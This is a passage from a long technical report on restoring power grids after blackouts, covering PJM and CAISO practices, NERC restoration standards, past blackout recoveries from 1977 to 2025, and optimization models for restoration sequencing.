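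PJM already distinguishes among generators when it calculates whether an island could survive a sudden loss. It assumes that a steam unit can pick up 5 percent of its rating, a hydro unit 15 percent and a combustion turbine 25 percent. An island with 300 megawatts of steam, 100 of hydro and 400 of combustion turbines could therefore absorb 130 megawatts, while the simple 5 percent rule allows 40. The island needs the 130-megawatt margin in case a generator fails, so it isn't available for routine pickups. But the difference between the two figures suggests that the simple rule can slow restoration considerably where combustion turbines dominate.

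The size of a block is also uncertain. Basler, a relay maker, explains in a technical paper that customers who have been without power draw a brief surge as motors start, followed by a longer period of high demand. Thermostats normally switch heaters and air conditioners on at different times, but after an outage most of the units need to run at once. If a neighborhood's heaters usually run 40 percent of the time, their demand could be two and a half times normal when power returns. A heating load that averages 10 megawatts would then draw 25, well over the 15-megawatt limit with A and the blackstart unit online. This extra demand, called "cold load pickup," fades as the thermostats go back to switching at different times, so an operator may have to wait before adding the next block.

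PJM advises against restoring circuits with underfrequency relays early, because an ordinary load pickup could lower frequency enough to trip them. If many tripped together, frequency could rise too far. As the island grows, operators can add these circuits, starting with those whose relays act at the lowest frequency.

Operators may also have to disconnect customers again. Another exercise in the PJM guide describes an island with 900 megawatts of load, where frequency is 59.48 hertz and falling. The PJM slides suggest shedding 6 to 10 percent of load for each hertz of recovery needed. At that rate, returning to 60 hertz would require shedding about 28 to 47 megawatts, and more if generation is still declining.

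### When the grid no longer dictates the next load

As more generators come online, the size and location of each load pickup matter less. With 10,000 megawatts running, the 5 percent rule allows a block of 500 megawatts, far more than an operator would normally connect in one step. Eventually frequency and voltage no longer determine which load comes next, and the duty under R1 to carry out the plan ends.

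PJM's manual gives a practical sign that an island is near this point. Its operators keep calculating whether the island could survive losing its largest source until all the connected systems agree that it has more than enough reserve. For frequency, at least, the decision then rests on a calculation and an agreement rather than one person's impression. Voltage may still restrict the next choice in an area with long, lightly loaded lines.

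Once a utility's own island is stable, PJM ranks a neighboring utility's request for cranking power, the electricity needed to start a plant, above reconnecting more of the first utility's customers. This may be hard to explain to a town that still has no power, but another large plant can soon supply far more power than it took to start.

The operator also has to join islands together, under Part 1.7 within its own system and with the reliability coordinator's involvement beyond it. Under Part 1.9, the operator hands responsibility for balancing generation and demand back to the balancing authority. PJM takes over this responsibility one island at a time, after checking that its measurements there are accurate. At first, its staff dispatch generators manually, without an energy market.

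### Departing from the plan

A storm may destroy a cranking path that the plan specifies. Under Requirement R7 of EOP-005 version 2, if a plan "cannot be executed as expected", the transmission operator had to use its restoration strategies instead. A NERC draft from June 2016 shows the whole requirement struck out.

In its petition asking FERC to approve version 3, NERC (2017) explained that it deleted the separate duty to implement the plan as redundant, because R1 now covered carrying out the plan as well as writing it. NERC said operators could still depart from a plan they could not carry out, "so long as that approach is outlined in their strategies" under Part 1.1, and that it did not intend the change to reduce their ability to adapt.

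The redundancy argument works for the first half of R7, which required operators to implement the plan. It is weaker for the second half, because the NERC text of version 3 does not expressly address a plan that fails. An operator can reasonably argue that the strategies are part of the plan, so following them counts as implementing it, but that defense now depends on what the planners wrote. Version 2 also accepted evidence that a company had implemented its plan "or restoration plan strategies", while version 3 mentions only the plan.

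PJM's manual fills this gap well by requiring operators to adapt. When actual conditions differ from those that planners studied, its System Operator "shall use professional judgment to modify" the plan. Utilities must coordinate any departure from their approved plans with PJM, but a utility cut off from its neighbors can reconnect or disconnect customers in whatever way, and at whatever speed, it considers reasonable. The manual doesn't fully explain how these two rules fit together, which could matter if the phones are down. A utility could resolve this in its own plan by listing a substitute for each cranking path and naming who may choose another route if both fail and nobody can reach PJM.

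## The reliability coordinator's authority to reconnect islands

A transmission operator's restoration plan covers joining islands within its own system. When the islands belong to different companies, a failed connection can black out customers who had already got their power back, so the reliability coordinator directs the work. EOP-006-3 requires the coordinator to write criteria for these connections but lets it decide what they are.

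### What has to match

When two islands each have running generators, their voltages rise and fall independently. Before anyone closes the breaker between them, the voltages on its two sides must be synchronized, which means matched in size, frequency and phase angle (the point each has reached in its cycle). PJM notes that synchronization is unnecessary when one area feeds a neighbor with no generators running.

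If both sides have the same voltage V and differ in phase by an angle δ, the voltage across the open breaker is

2 · V · sin(δ / 2)

At 10 degrees this voltage is 17 percent of V, at 60 degrees it equals V, and at 180 degrees it is twice V. When the breaker closes, the voltage drives a surge of current, and the generators on both sides jerk toward a common position. PSRC, a committee of engineers who specialize in protective relays, divides the consequences of a failed synchronization into electrical and mechanical transients. PJM warns of significant equipment damage and possible shutdown of one or both areas.

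When two islands differ in frequency by Δf hertz, the phase angle between them changes by 360 · Δf degrees every second. With a difference of 0.05 hertz, they come into phase every 20 seconds, and the angle moves about 2 degrees in the tenth of a second a breaker takes to close. With a difference of 0.5 hertz, it moves 18 degrees in that time. Two islands can therefore both be within PJM's restoration range of 59.75 to 61 hertz and still differ too much in frequency to be joined.

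PJM prefers that the smaller area adjust its frequency, because this takes less power. PJM's rule of thumb is that changing generation by 1 percent of load moves frequency by 0.1 hertz. A 0.1 hertz change takes 3 megawatts in an island with 300 megawatts of load and 9 megawatts in one with 900.

The person closing the breaker watches a synchroscope, a dial whose pointer turns at a speed set by the frequency difference between the islands. PJM forbids trying to reconnect them without either a synchroscope or a synchro-check relay, which blocks the breaker from closing unless the differences between the islands are within set limits. According to FERC, NERC once cited operating a synchroscope as an example of the unusual tasks that field crews need restoration training for. The required training is two hours every two years, which is little preparation for a step that can damage a power plant.

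### Why an island may be safer alone

A joined system has more spinning mass to steady its frequency, and it can share reserves. Suppose two islands, North and South, each keep enough reserve to survive losing their largest generator:

| | North | South | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | 300 MW | 900 MW | 1,200 MW |
| Generating capacity online | 400 MW | 1,200 MW | 1,600 MW |
| Reserve for the largest single loss | 100 MW | 200 MW | 200 MW |
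| Capacity left for more customers | 0 | 100 MW | 200 MW |
| Largest load pickup under the 5 percent rule | 20 MW | 60 MW | 80 MW |

North can't reconnect any more customers on its own without using its reserve. Joining the islands frees 100 megawatts, because the same reserve can cover a failure in either island.

But a disturbance in one island can then spread to the other. The new line can also fail, and if most of the shared reserve is in South, North suddenly loses it. Before operators make the first connection, PJM therefore has them choose additional lines to close. It also requires each area to show that it can control its own frequency and voltage and is strong enough to withstand being connected. If North's frequency still swings widely whenever operators reconnect a block of customers, both islands may be safer if North first starts another generator.

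### What the coordinator's plan must contain

Under Requirement R1 of NERC's EOP-006-3, *System Restoration Coordination*, the reliability coordinator's restoration plan takes effect when blackstart resources are used to re-energize a shutdown area, when a separation occurs between neighboring reliability coordinators, or when an energized island forms within the coordinator's area. A transmission operator must carry out its own plan only when part of the grid has shut down and needs blackstart resources. If a storm splits the grid into two islands and both keep running, the coordinator's plan applies even if no transmission operator's plan does.

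The reliability coordinator's restoration plan stays in effect until all the coordinator's transmission operators are interconnected and its area is connected to every neighboring coordinator's area. It can therefore outlast the transmission operators' plans, which end once operators no longer have to choose the next load to restore based on the need to control frequency or voltage.

The plan must have six parts:

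- A high-level strategy, with minimum criteria for meeting the plan's objectives
- Criteria and conditions for reconnecting transmission operators with each other and with neighboring coordinators' areas
- Reporting requirements
- Criteria for sharing information
- A statement that the coordinator is the primary contact for information about the restoration
- Criteria for returning operations to the balancing authority

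NERC does not set a frequency, a voltage or an amount of reserve for any of these. NERC's *System Restoration Coordination* (2008), an early draft of version 2, would have required the coordinator to identify acceptable voltage and frequency limits, but the final version omitted this. Transmission operators must still put such limits in their own plans. PJM's 2023 manual listed the minimum criteria in its strategy: power for nuclear plants, connections among its transmission owners and connections to all neighboring coordinators. Only power for nuclear plants had a target time.

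Under R2, the coordinator must send a new or revised plan to its transmission operators and neighboring coordinators within 30 days. Under R4, a neighbor has 60 days from receipt to review the plan and give written notice of any conflict, and the coordinators must resolve it within 30 days of that notice. Two incompatible plans can therefore be in force for about four months without anyone missing a deadline. For example, one coordinator might plan to energize a shared line that its neighbor plans to keep open.

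If the two coordinators disagree, R4 does not specify who decides. A coordinator that reviews the plan on time but leaves a conflict unresolved does not fall into the most severe class of violation.

### FERC's questions in 2010 and 2011

In November 2010 FERC proposed to approve version 2 of both restoration standards, but it asked why a coordinator did not have to verify its plan by simulation or testing, as transmission operators did. NERC and two industry groups replied that the coordinator's plan was essentially a compilation of plans the transmission operators had already verified. In Order No. 749, issued in March 2011, FERC agreed that a separate requirement would be largely redundant, and noted that the coordinator's drills would also expose problems.

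The compilation argument is weak where islands join, because two companies can each verify that their own plan works without studying what happens when their islands connect. Drills can fill that gap, but only if the coordinator chooses a scenario that includes that connection.

FERC had also asked whether coordinators needed their own list of blackstart resources, but concluded that they could get the information from the transmission operators' plans, which they already hold. FERC had also proposed that companies test the communications equipment they would need in a restoration. Commenters objected that another standard, COM-001, already covered this. FERC found that COM-001 did not apply to generator operators or distribution providers, and told NERC to close that gap in COM-001. This matters for reconnection because the control room has to direct people at a substation and at power plants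 while the frequencies are being matched. FERC put off a proposal to collect data on how restoration exercises went.

Finally, FERC asked what a transmission operator should do if the coordinator rejected its plan. The city of Santa Clara, California, wanted operators to have a right of appeal when they believed they could not do what the coordinator asked. FERC declined, calling the coordinator the "ultimate arbiter" of whether transmission operators' plans are compatible, but R4 provides no such arbiter between two neighboring coordinators.

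### The duty that NERC removed

Earlier versions of NERC's standards expressly required the coordinator to take part when companies joined their islands. Version 1 of EOP-005, *System Restoration Plans* (2006), allowed transmission operators to reconnect an isolated area if voltage, frequency and phase angle permitted and the coordinator approved. Operators also had to consider the size of the area, the capacity of the connecting lines and the number of places where they could synchronize. Version 1 of EOP-006, *Reliability Coordination* (2006), required coordinators to "approve, communicate, and coordinate" the joining of major islands.

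Version 2 of EOP-006 required the coordinator to "coordinate or authorize" resynchronization across company boundaries, and to fall back on the strategies in its plan if the attempt did not go as expected. NERC's *System Restoration Coordination* (2016), a marked-up draft of version 3, strikes out this requirement and the evidence that auditors would have looked for, such as voice recordings and operator logs. NERC also removed a matching requirement from EOP-005 that transmission operators get the coordinator's permission.

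In its 2017 petition to FERC, NERC adopted an expert panel's view that the coordinator's role in reconnecting islands was "a logical action that does not require a standard". It argued that the definition of a reliability coordinator and the new duty to "develop and implement" a plan both covered the task. For the transmission operators' role, it relied on IRO-001, a separate standard that gave coordinators "clear decision-making authority" to direct other companies. Part 1.3 of EOP-005-3 also requires each transmission operator to have procedures for reconnecting with others "under the direction of" its coordinator.

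NERC was right that the coordinator kept its authority, but version 3 deleted the duty to use it. Under version 2, a coordinator that let two companies join their islands without coordinating or authorizing the connection committed a violation in the most severe class. Under version 3, an auditor would probably have to show that the coordinator failed to carry out its own plan, so the outcome would depend on what that plan required. The requirement for reconnection criteria did not replace the deleted duty, because version 2 already contained that requirement.

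NERC also deleted a requirement to have Operating Processes for restoring the interconnection, calling it redundant with the criteria. The two overlap, but the criteria establish only when islands may join. The steps for joining them now have to come mainly from the procedures that each transmission operator writes for itself under Part 1.3.

### Criteria in two coordinators' plans

The deletion has not ended real-time approval at PJM or at CAISO, whose RC West division is the reliability coordinator for much of the West. The table compares PJM's 2026 manual with CAISO's *Reliability Coordinator Area Restoration Plan* (2024):

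| | PJM | CAISO (RC West) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Required to connect two transmission owners | Required to synchronize islands of adjacent transmission operators or connect to another coordinator's area |
| Frequency during restoration | 59.75 to 61 Hz | At least within 59.5 to 60.5 Hz while stabilizing islands |
| Voltage during restoration | Generally 90 to 105% of nominal | Within established limits |
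| Ability to survive a failure | Reserves cover the largest single loss | The joined island can withstand any credible single failure |
| Frequency control | Capacity equal to about 2% of load | Operators agree which island is mainly responsible |
| Differences at the breaker | Frequencies matched, voltages as close as possible | Operators agree the allowable differences in frequency, voltage and phase angle |

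CAISO also requires notice, but not permission, before a transmission operator synchronizes an island with more than 500 megawatts of load within its own system, unless the coordinator has authorized this in advance. A transmission operator can refuse the coordinator's instruction if following it is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements.

Neither coordinator's main text gives a maximum phase angle for closing the breaker, with good reason, because the safe angle depends on the equipment and the strength of the two islands. But operators could lose time if they have to agree on limits during a blackout instead of beforehand. CAISO may give further guidance in an attachment, "Restoration Principles", which its *Operating Procedures Index List* (2026) marks as too sensitive to publish.

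CAISO has since tightened its control over restoration in widespread blackouts. Under a revision that took effect on 9 July, the coordinator may approve further restoration only after a coordinated assessment and stabilization (CAISO, *Notification of revised RC West operating procedures RC0310 and RC0460*, 2026). This reduces the risk of companies working against each other, but a company that is ready early may have to wait for the others.

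### What measurements can and can't settle

Measured limits can determine whether it is safe to close the breaker at a given moment, and a synchro-check relay already enforces them. If the companies report their generation and load accurately, software can also calculate whether the joined area would have enough reserve and whether the connecting line could carry the expected flow.

Deciding whether an island is steady enough to join takes judgment as well as measurement. A plan could require frequency to stay within 0.1 hertz of its target for 15 minutes, which would give both companies the same test. Someone would still have to choose those figures, and a longer test would make customers wait longer for power.

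The timing of the connection can't be reduced to a limit in the same way, because the benefits and the risks may fall on different people. Suppose joining North and South now, rather than in an hour, would let North supply another 100 megawatts of customer demand for that hour, but a failed attempt would black out both islands for six hours, a loss of 7,200 megawatt-hours. Joining now would save energy on average only if the chance of failure were below about 1.4 percent.

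If joining had a 1 percent chance of failure, North would gain 81 megawatt-hours on average and South would lose 54. South's operator could reasonably prefer to wait, even though the two areas together would be better off joining. At 2 percent, the two together would be better off waiting. Operators have few past attempts to estimate such small probabilities from. An hour's delay can also do more harm than this calculation includes if a nuclear plant needs off-site power or a substation's batteries are running down.

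South would also take on some of North's future shortages. After areas join, PJM divides any load shedding for frequency control in proportion to their connected load, so an order to shed 60 megawatts would require 15 from North and 45 from South. PJM does not reallocate load that an area shed before joining.

The reliability coordinator is the right body to make this choice, because it can see both areas and doesn't answer only to the customers of one. But the wording of its plan can bias the decision. NYISO's *Emergency Operations Manual* (2025), which governs New York's grid, requires staff to "expedite and coordinate" synchronization, while CAISO's plan has the coordinator determine when synchronization is "appropriate". A better plan would state how much risk to a stable area the coordinator will accept to speed up recovery elsewhere, and which urgent needs, such as power for a nuclear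 plant, justify accepting more risk.

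## How operators restored past blackouts

Few grid operators have to rebuild a collapsed grid, so much of what engineers know about restoration comes from a handful of large blackouts. In most of them, part of the grid survived or a neighbor still had power, and operators restored the rest outward from there. Blackstart resources mattered less than they do in plans written for a total blackout.

| Blackout | Where the first power came from | Recovery time |
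|---|---|---|
| New York City, July 1977 | Neighboring grids | About 25 hours to all customers |
| New York State, August 2003 | A surviving island upstate | About 30 hours to all customers |
| Ontario, August 2003 | Surviving hydro plants | 13 hours to a basic grid, about 30 to most customers |
| Southeastern Michigan, August 2003 | Ties to neighbors | Up to two days |
| San Diego, September 2011 | Neighboring grids | Up to 12 hours |
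| Spain, April 2025 | Ties to France and Morocco, and blackstart hydro plants | 15.5 hours to all substations, 18.5 to nearly all demand |
| Portugal, April 2025 | Blackstart plants | 12 hours to the whole transmission grid |

The restoration times are only roughly comparable, because a utility can energize every substation hours before it reconnects the last customer. The 1977 and 2003 blackouts also happened before US reliability standards became mandatory, so although they show how operators used their plans, they can't show how well EOP-005 or EOP-006 works.

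### New York City in 1977

Consolidated Edison, New York City's utility, lost its whole system at about 9:36 p.m. on 13 July 1977. Neighboring grids still had power, so the company did not have to depend on blackstart resources alone. Even so, only about half its customers had power by early the next afternoon, and the last ones waited until about 10:40 that night. High voltages caused by the city's underground cables probably limited how quickly operators could extend the energized area.

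### New York State in 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 began in Ohio and reached about 50 million people shortly after 4:10 p.m. In New York State, load fell from about 28,700 megawatts to 5,716 in ten minutes, according to NYISO's *Blackout August 14, 2003 Final Report* (2005). An electrical island upstate kept running, mainly on hydro plants at Niagara and on the St. Lawrence River, along with a direct-current link from Quebec. The restoration plan was meant to build a minimum network, but about 60 percent of that network was still in service, and two of the plan's three blackstart sites had never stopped running.

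At 4:27 operators ordered the third site, the Blenheim-Gilboa pumped-storage plant, to start. Its units started as planned, but staff could not connect them to the island because the voltages on the two sides of the breaker were too far apart. The plant's synchroscope also behaved erratically until someone switched to a backup. At 7:05 operators restored another line, which steadied the voltage, and the plant then joined the island, more than two and a half hours after it was ordered to start.

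NYISO's first priority was to reconnect the island to PJM and the rest of the Eastern Interconnection, which would steady its frequency. But some customers were getting power back before there was enough generation to supply them, and the frequency was falling. At 6:01 NYISO ordered the utility Niagara Mohawk to shed 300 megawatts of load. A minute later, the first attempt to reconnect to PJM, at the Ramapo substation, failed because the two systems' frequencies were too far apart.

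Operators at the New York Power Authority, which runs the big hydro plants, balanced the island in other ways. They adjusted imports from Quebec in steps of 100 megawatts and switched off three production lines at an aluminum plant in rotation. They also opened two lines that supplied about 100 megawatts of load in Ontario. That load was resupplied from Quebec about an hour later. NYISO credits these measures with sparing homes and businesses in the north of the state from further cuts.

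The island joined PJM at 6:52, without anyone in the control room noticing. A relay at South Ripley, in the far west of the state, still had a reclosing attempt pending from the original collapse, and it closed the breaker once the two sides matched closely enough. At 7:06 NYISO told Con Edison to make the connection at Ramapo. The technician there saw the synchroscope's pointer at twelve o'clock, most likely because the two grids were already joined, and closed the second link.

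The relay made the connection that operators had tried and failed to make 50 minutes earlier, but only because people at several companies had spent that time matching generation to load. For at least 14 minutes, the operators were wrong about which parts of their grid were connected. This did no harm, but an operator who thinks an island is still separate may adjust its generators to correct a frequency that the whole interconnection now controls. A relay that recloses automatically would also bypass the real-time approval that PJM and CAISO now require for such a connection.

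Once frequency was steady, operators extended two lines of substations south toward New York City and joined them just after midnight. They made New England wait to reconnect until the second route was complete, because voltage near Albany was too high before then. New England reconnected at 1:53 a.m. Long Island's utility had meanwhile used its own gas turbines to build four electrical islands of several hundred megawatts each. It joined them and connected to the mainland at 5:12.

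By 8 a.m. on Friday, 64 percent of the state's load was back, but demand was rising faster than generators could return to service. On a conference call, the utilities agreed that each company's share of any load shedding would now be based on the load it was serving at that moment. This made sense because a company with most of its load still out had little left to shed. At 9:33 NYISO ordered 300 megawatts shed, and by 10:24 it had told the utilities to restore all of it.

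Every utility reported full restoration by 10:30 that night. NYISO describes this as less than 30 hours, although its own timeline gives slightly more.

### Ontario in 2003

Ontario lost about 23,000 megawatts of load, according to the Independent Electricity Market Operator's *August 2003 Blackout* (2004), a review by the province's grid operator and other companies that took part in the restoration. The northwest kept its power through ties to Manitoba and Minnesota. Elsewhere, four groups of hydro units were still running. The two largest, Beck near Niagara Falls and Saunders on the St. Lawrence, were sending more than 80 percent of their output to New York.

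Operators later found that Beck and Saunders were connected through New York, so Ontario was trying to rebuild from the same island whose frequency NYISO was struggling to hold. Restoration in southern Ontario almost stopped for a time while operators on both sides of the border steadied the frequency.

Meanwhile, the batteries that powered controls at Ontario's substations were draining, and some ran out before grid power returned. About 89 minutes into the blackout, a standby generator failed at a central control center, and operators lost remote monitoring and control of more than half the province's transmission stations. Staff had to travel to the stations and work the equipment by hand. Switching to local control sometimes also disabled the synchro-check relays needed to join islands safely.

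The plan required companies to open more than 2,000 circuit breakers immediately, without waiting for instructions. Some did not, so the grid operator had to call them to request or confirm each opening. These calls added to the many from companies reporting their condition, as the procedures required. Conference calls dropped, and operators became reluctant to end a call once they had the right people on it, which tied up the lines and the people.

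The grid operator assigned separate staff to each restoration path so that work could proceed on several at once. When equipment trouble delayed the path from Saunders, the operator stopped building toward it from Chats Falls, a hydro plant on the Ottawa River, and extended the Chats Falls path toward the Toronto area instead. It then moved the Saunders path from 230-kilovolt lines to 500-kilovolt lines.

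A maintenance crew at Great Lakes Power, a small utility in northern Ontario, decided on its own to isolate a generating station and restart a unit to supply the station's own equipment before the pressure in its governor system fell too low. This was one of the most useful decisions, and it allowed the utility to rebuild its grid as three islands and wait for permission to connect them.

Ontario had a basic grid again at 5:20 a.m., 13 hours and 9 minutes after the collapse. It still lacked enough generation, so utilities had to rotate outages while restoring customers. Officials had to remove water treatment plants and Toronto's transit system from the outage schedules. As in Texas in 2021, the list of critical customers was adequate only for a short outage.

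The operators in Ontario and Michigan also agreed to keep their grids apart until engineers had studied what happened, and they reconnected them on the evening of 17 August. Meanwhile, Ontario was so short of power that its government asked everyone to halve their consumption. But the delay probably did little harm, since Michigan was short of power too and nobody yet understood why the ties had failed.

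### Michigan in 2003

Detroit Edison, the utility for the Detroit area, lost nearly all its load and generation in the blackout of August 14, 2003. Two units at its St. Clair plant kept running in an island of about 89 megawatts, and several ties to neighboring utilities were still energized. The company's restoration plan dated from a 1965 blackout and had been updated many times. Staff used the plan "as a guideline", according to the Michigan Public Service Commission's *Report on August 14th Blackout* (2003).

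One team worked in the north, using ties to Consumers Energy, the other large utility in the state, and had power at the St. Clair plant by 8:15 p.m. A second team worked in the south and used a tie to FirstEnergy, in Ohio, to get power to the Monroe plant and the Fermi nuclear plant later that evening. A release of hydrocarbons at an oil refinery forced an evacuation and blocked several of the southern team's routes. The team could not get power to the River Rouge plant until after 7 a.m., and needed police support to reach some of the southern plants.

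The Michigan Public Service Commission gave two reasons why restoration in Michigan was slower than in other states. The first was that Detroit Edison's software for dispatching repair crews had no emergency power. Staff faxed work orders to regional centers, and some crews had to drive back to collect their next job.

The second reason was that rupture disks burst at four generating units. These disks are designed to burst in a sudden shutdown to relieve steam pressure, and without them some turbines might have been out of service for months. But workers have to replace burst disks before a unit can restart. Only one of the four units was back by the end of Saturday 16 August, compared with nine of the 13 whose disks held, though this is a small sample.

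Consumers Energy kept most of its grid running but lost power in southeastern Michigan. It restored that area by 10:05 p.m., relying on three heavily loaded 138-kilovolt lines. At 10:30 one of the lines tripped, the other two overloaded, and the area lost power again. Up to 70,100 customers were without power until about 1:35 a.m.

Each line had been within its continuous limit, but the area could not survive the loss of one. Operators could have reduced the load on the lines by leaving some customers without power, but those customers might have had to wait a long time, because the first generator at the local power plant did not return until 9:30 on Friday morning. Risking a three-hour repeat outage may have been reasonable to avoid an outage that lasted all night.

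After the second outage, the operators became more cautious. They limited flow on the line that had failed to the highest level it had sustained before. On Friday morning they disconnected some industrial customers and four smaller lines to stay within that limit.

Lansing's city utility had a simpler task because Consumers Energy could supply power to its plants from outside. The city utility had a path for that power by 6:30 p.m. and reconnected its last customers at 4:21 a.m.

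### Ohio in 2003

In northeastern Ohio, about 1.2 million customers lost power, and restoration ran into Saturday 16 August. FirstEnergy, the main utility there, still had energized lines at the edge of the blackout, including the tie that helped Detroit Edison restart the Monroe plant. Investigators concentrated on the failures in Ohio that had started the blackout, such as the loss of FirstEnergy's control room alarms almost two hours earlier. Their work therefore provides much more information about what operators missed that afternoon than about their decisions that night.

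### San Diego in 2011

The *FERC/NERC Staff Report on the September 8, 2011 Blackout* (2012) says that the Southwest outage developed in 11 minutes and affected about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Mexico. The whole San Diego area lost power. Each utility could draw on a part of its own grid, or a neighbor's, that was still energized, so none needed its blackstart plan. NERC's *September 2011 Southwest Blackout Event* reports that some San Diego customers waited up to 12 hours for power. Con Edison also had energized neighbors in 1977 but took more than twice as long to restore service, so outside help does not by itself determine how fast a city recovers.

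### Spain and Portugal in 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, describes the blackout in *28 April 2025 Blackout* as the most severe on the European grid in more than 20 years. Its panel of 49 experts published a factual report that October and a final report in March 2026, and both cover the restoration.

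Spain got power from its neighbors almost at once. Operators re-energized a line from France at 12:44 p.m. and the link to Morocco at 1:04, according to the Wikipedia article *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*. Spanish hydro plants began their blackstart procedures by about 1:30. By 3:30, eight electrical islands were running in Spain, Power Peak Digest reported, citing the panel's factual findings.

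Portugal could not get power from a neighbor in the first hours, because its only land border is with Spain, which was also blacked out. Its first blackstart plant did not start successfully until 4:11 p.m., more than three and a half hours after the collapse, and its second started at 5:26. Portugal still restored its full transmission grid by 12:22 a.m., while Spain took until 4:00. Spain had received power from France early on, but it probably took longer because its grid is much larger and it had many more islands to join.

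The panel attributed delays to failed blackstart attempts and to lines that tripped repeatedly after operators had energized them. Almost half the affected area was connected by 10 p.m., according to heise's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), reported that 99.95 percent of demand was restored by 7 the next morning.

### Choices outside the written sequence

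In several of these cases, operators had to decide whether to keep reconnecting customers or hold back. New York and Consumers Energy in Michigan both reconnected customers and later had to disconnect some again. A rule such as the 5 percent limit on each load pickup would not have been enough to decide either case, because the problem in New York was the total load compared with the available generation, and in Michigan it was the strength of three lines.

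Operators also had to choose new routes when the planned ones failed. A plan can list alternatives to a damaged line, but Detroit Edison's planners could hardly have planned for a refinery evacuation. In Ontario, staff had to choose between paths where batteries were running out at different times, often without remote measurements showing which stations still worked.

Operators had to decide how far to trust the information they had. Just after the collapse, Consumers Energy believed it was generating too little power, but the high frequency indicated too much. Its operators kept generation steady until they knew more. They also believed that their automatic load shedding relays had tripped, and sent crews from other parts of the state to reset them, but then found that the relays had not tripped.

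Operators gave some customers priority for reasons that had little to do with the grid's electrical needs. Detroit Edison worked with the head of the city's water department to pick the four pumping stations that would help most, because hospitals could not operate without water. All four had power by early Friday evening.

NYISO managers had to create roles that nobody had defined or practiced before. One group planned the next steps with the utilities while the System Operators carried out the current ones, and another group kept in touch with neighboring grids. NYISO judged that the arrangement had worked and recommended writing it into the procedures.

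Successes like this are easier to find in the record than decisions that delayed restoration. The companies that restored New York and Ontario also wrote the main reviews of their work. Both report problems, and Ontario's openly describes unopened breakers and missed calls, but neither estimates how many hours each problem added. A regulator reviewed Michigan's restoration, found the utilities' work "fully acceptable", and blamed the slow recovery on software and rupture disks rather than on anyone's decisions.

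A poor choice is also hard to recognize afterwards, because nobody knows how long the alternative would have taken. Ontario, for example, worked on several paths at once. This kept one blocked route from stopping the whole restoration, but several conference calls competed for the same few people at the control centers where paths met. The Independent Electricity Market Operator treated the overload as a reason to improve telephones and training. Working on fewer paths might have been faster, or it might have left more substations without batteries. To find out, investigators would need to know which options the operators considered and rejected, and operators rarely have time to write that down.

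## Optimization and machine learning for restoration planning

Engineers can use a computer model of the grid to compare thousands of restoration sequences, and researchers have written programs that search for the best one. Most of these programs treat restoration as a series of choices about which line, generator or block of customers to switch on next.

The number of sequences for putting equipment into service grows quickly, from about 3.6 million for ten pieces to about 1.3 trillion for fifteen. Many of these sequences are impossible because a line can't deliver power until a substation at one end has power, but far too many remain for a person to compare.

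### Restoration as an optimization problem

Zou and colleagues, who proposed replacing the 5 percent rule for load pickups, write the problem as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). This is an optimization problem in which every formula is a sum of variables multiplied by fixed numbers, and some variables can take only whole values. Let bᵢₖ be 1 if element i is on at step k and 0 if it is off. An element can be a bus, a line, a block of load, a generator or a battery. In simplified form, the program must

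maximize Σ wᵢ · bᵢₖ, over all elements i and steps k

subject to

bᵢₖ ≥ bᵢ,ₖ₋₁, for every element i

bₗₖ ≤ bₘ,ₖ₋₁ + bₙ,ₖ₋₁, for every line l between buses m and n

bᵢₖ ≤ bₘ,ₖ₋₁, for every generator i at bus m

bᵢₖ ≤ bₘₖ, for every block of load i at bus m

(generation at m) + (battery output at m) + (net flow into m) = (load switched on at m), for every bus m and step k

The first constraint keeps a restored element on. The next three require a line to be energized from a live bus, a generator's bus to be live one step before the generator starts, and a load to connect only to a live bus. The last enforces power balance. The program also switches on at most one element of each type per step.

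The objective favors faster restoration because it adds an element's weight, wᵢ, at every step the element is on. In a 50-step plan, a generator switched on at step 10 contributes its weight 41 times, and one switched on at step 40 contributes it 11 times.

Someone has to choose the weights. Zou and colleagues give generators far more weight than loads, and loads far more than lines and batteries, in keeping with Ontario's restoration guidelines. With those weights, the program will generally start a power plant before it reconnects a hospital. A planner could raise the hospital's weight or add a constraint that sets a deadline, such as restoring power to a nuclear plant by hour 4. The number of steps also matters, for the same reason the choice of horizon did in the earlier example of two generating units.

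A generator that needs outside power goes through four phases:

| Phase | Duration | Power at the generator's bus |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Until the program switches it on | None |
| Cranking | A fixed number of steps, c | The generator draws starting power |
| Ramping | A fixed number of steps | Output rises steadily from zero to the minimum stable level |
| Online | The rest of the plan | Output can vary between its minimum and maximum, within a limit on how fast it changes |

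The program can compute the phase from the on/off variable alone. The expression bᵢₖ − bᵢ,ₖ₋c equals 1 only if the generator is on now but was off c steps ago, which means it is still cranking. If it starts cranking at step 10 and needs five steps, the expression is 1 from step 10 to step 14 and 0 from step 15.

This model leaves out some of what makes restoration hard. It uses the DC model of power flow, which ignores voltage, so its plans could include a cranking path that a small blackstart unit can't energize safely. The model also requires restored elements to stay on, so its plans can't include disconnecting customers again, as NYISO did in 2003. Zou and colleagues plan to add voltage constraints and multiple islands in later work.

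### Predicting the lowest frequency

Zou and colleagues calculate the frequency dip after a pickup from the energy stored in the rotors and the speed at which the generators can respond, rather than from capacity alone. Their derivation becomes much simpler if we assume that the generators start raising their output immediately, at a constant combined rate of v megawatts per second. Frequency then falls until the increase matches the pickup, ΔP, and the largest dip is

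60 · ΔP² / (4 · H · S · v)

where S is the capacity online and H is, as before, the rotors' stored energy expressed in seconds. If the dip must not exceed F hertz, the largest safe pickup is

√(4 · H · S · v · F / 60)

For an island with 300 megawatts online and a limit of 1 hertz, this gives:

| Stored energy, H | Generator response, v | 5 percent rule | Largest pickup by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
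| 4 seconds | 3 MW per second | 15 MW | 15 MW |
| 2 seconds | 3 MW per second | 15 MW | 11 MW |
| 4 seconds | 12 MW per second | 15 MW | 31 MW |

The rule happens to be right in the first row, but is too loose in the second and too strict in the third. The full formula corrects for the delay between opening a steam valve and getting more power from the turbine, and for any contribution from batteries.

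The formula is hard to use inside the program because the safe pickup depends on which generators are online, which the program has yet to determine. Zou and colleagues therefore estimate the limits for the next several steps, solve the problem with those limits fixed, and keep only the first step of the solution. They then update the limits and solve again. This keeps each calculation manageable but doesn't guarantee the best overall plan.

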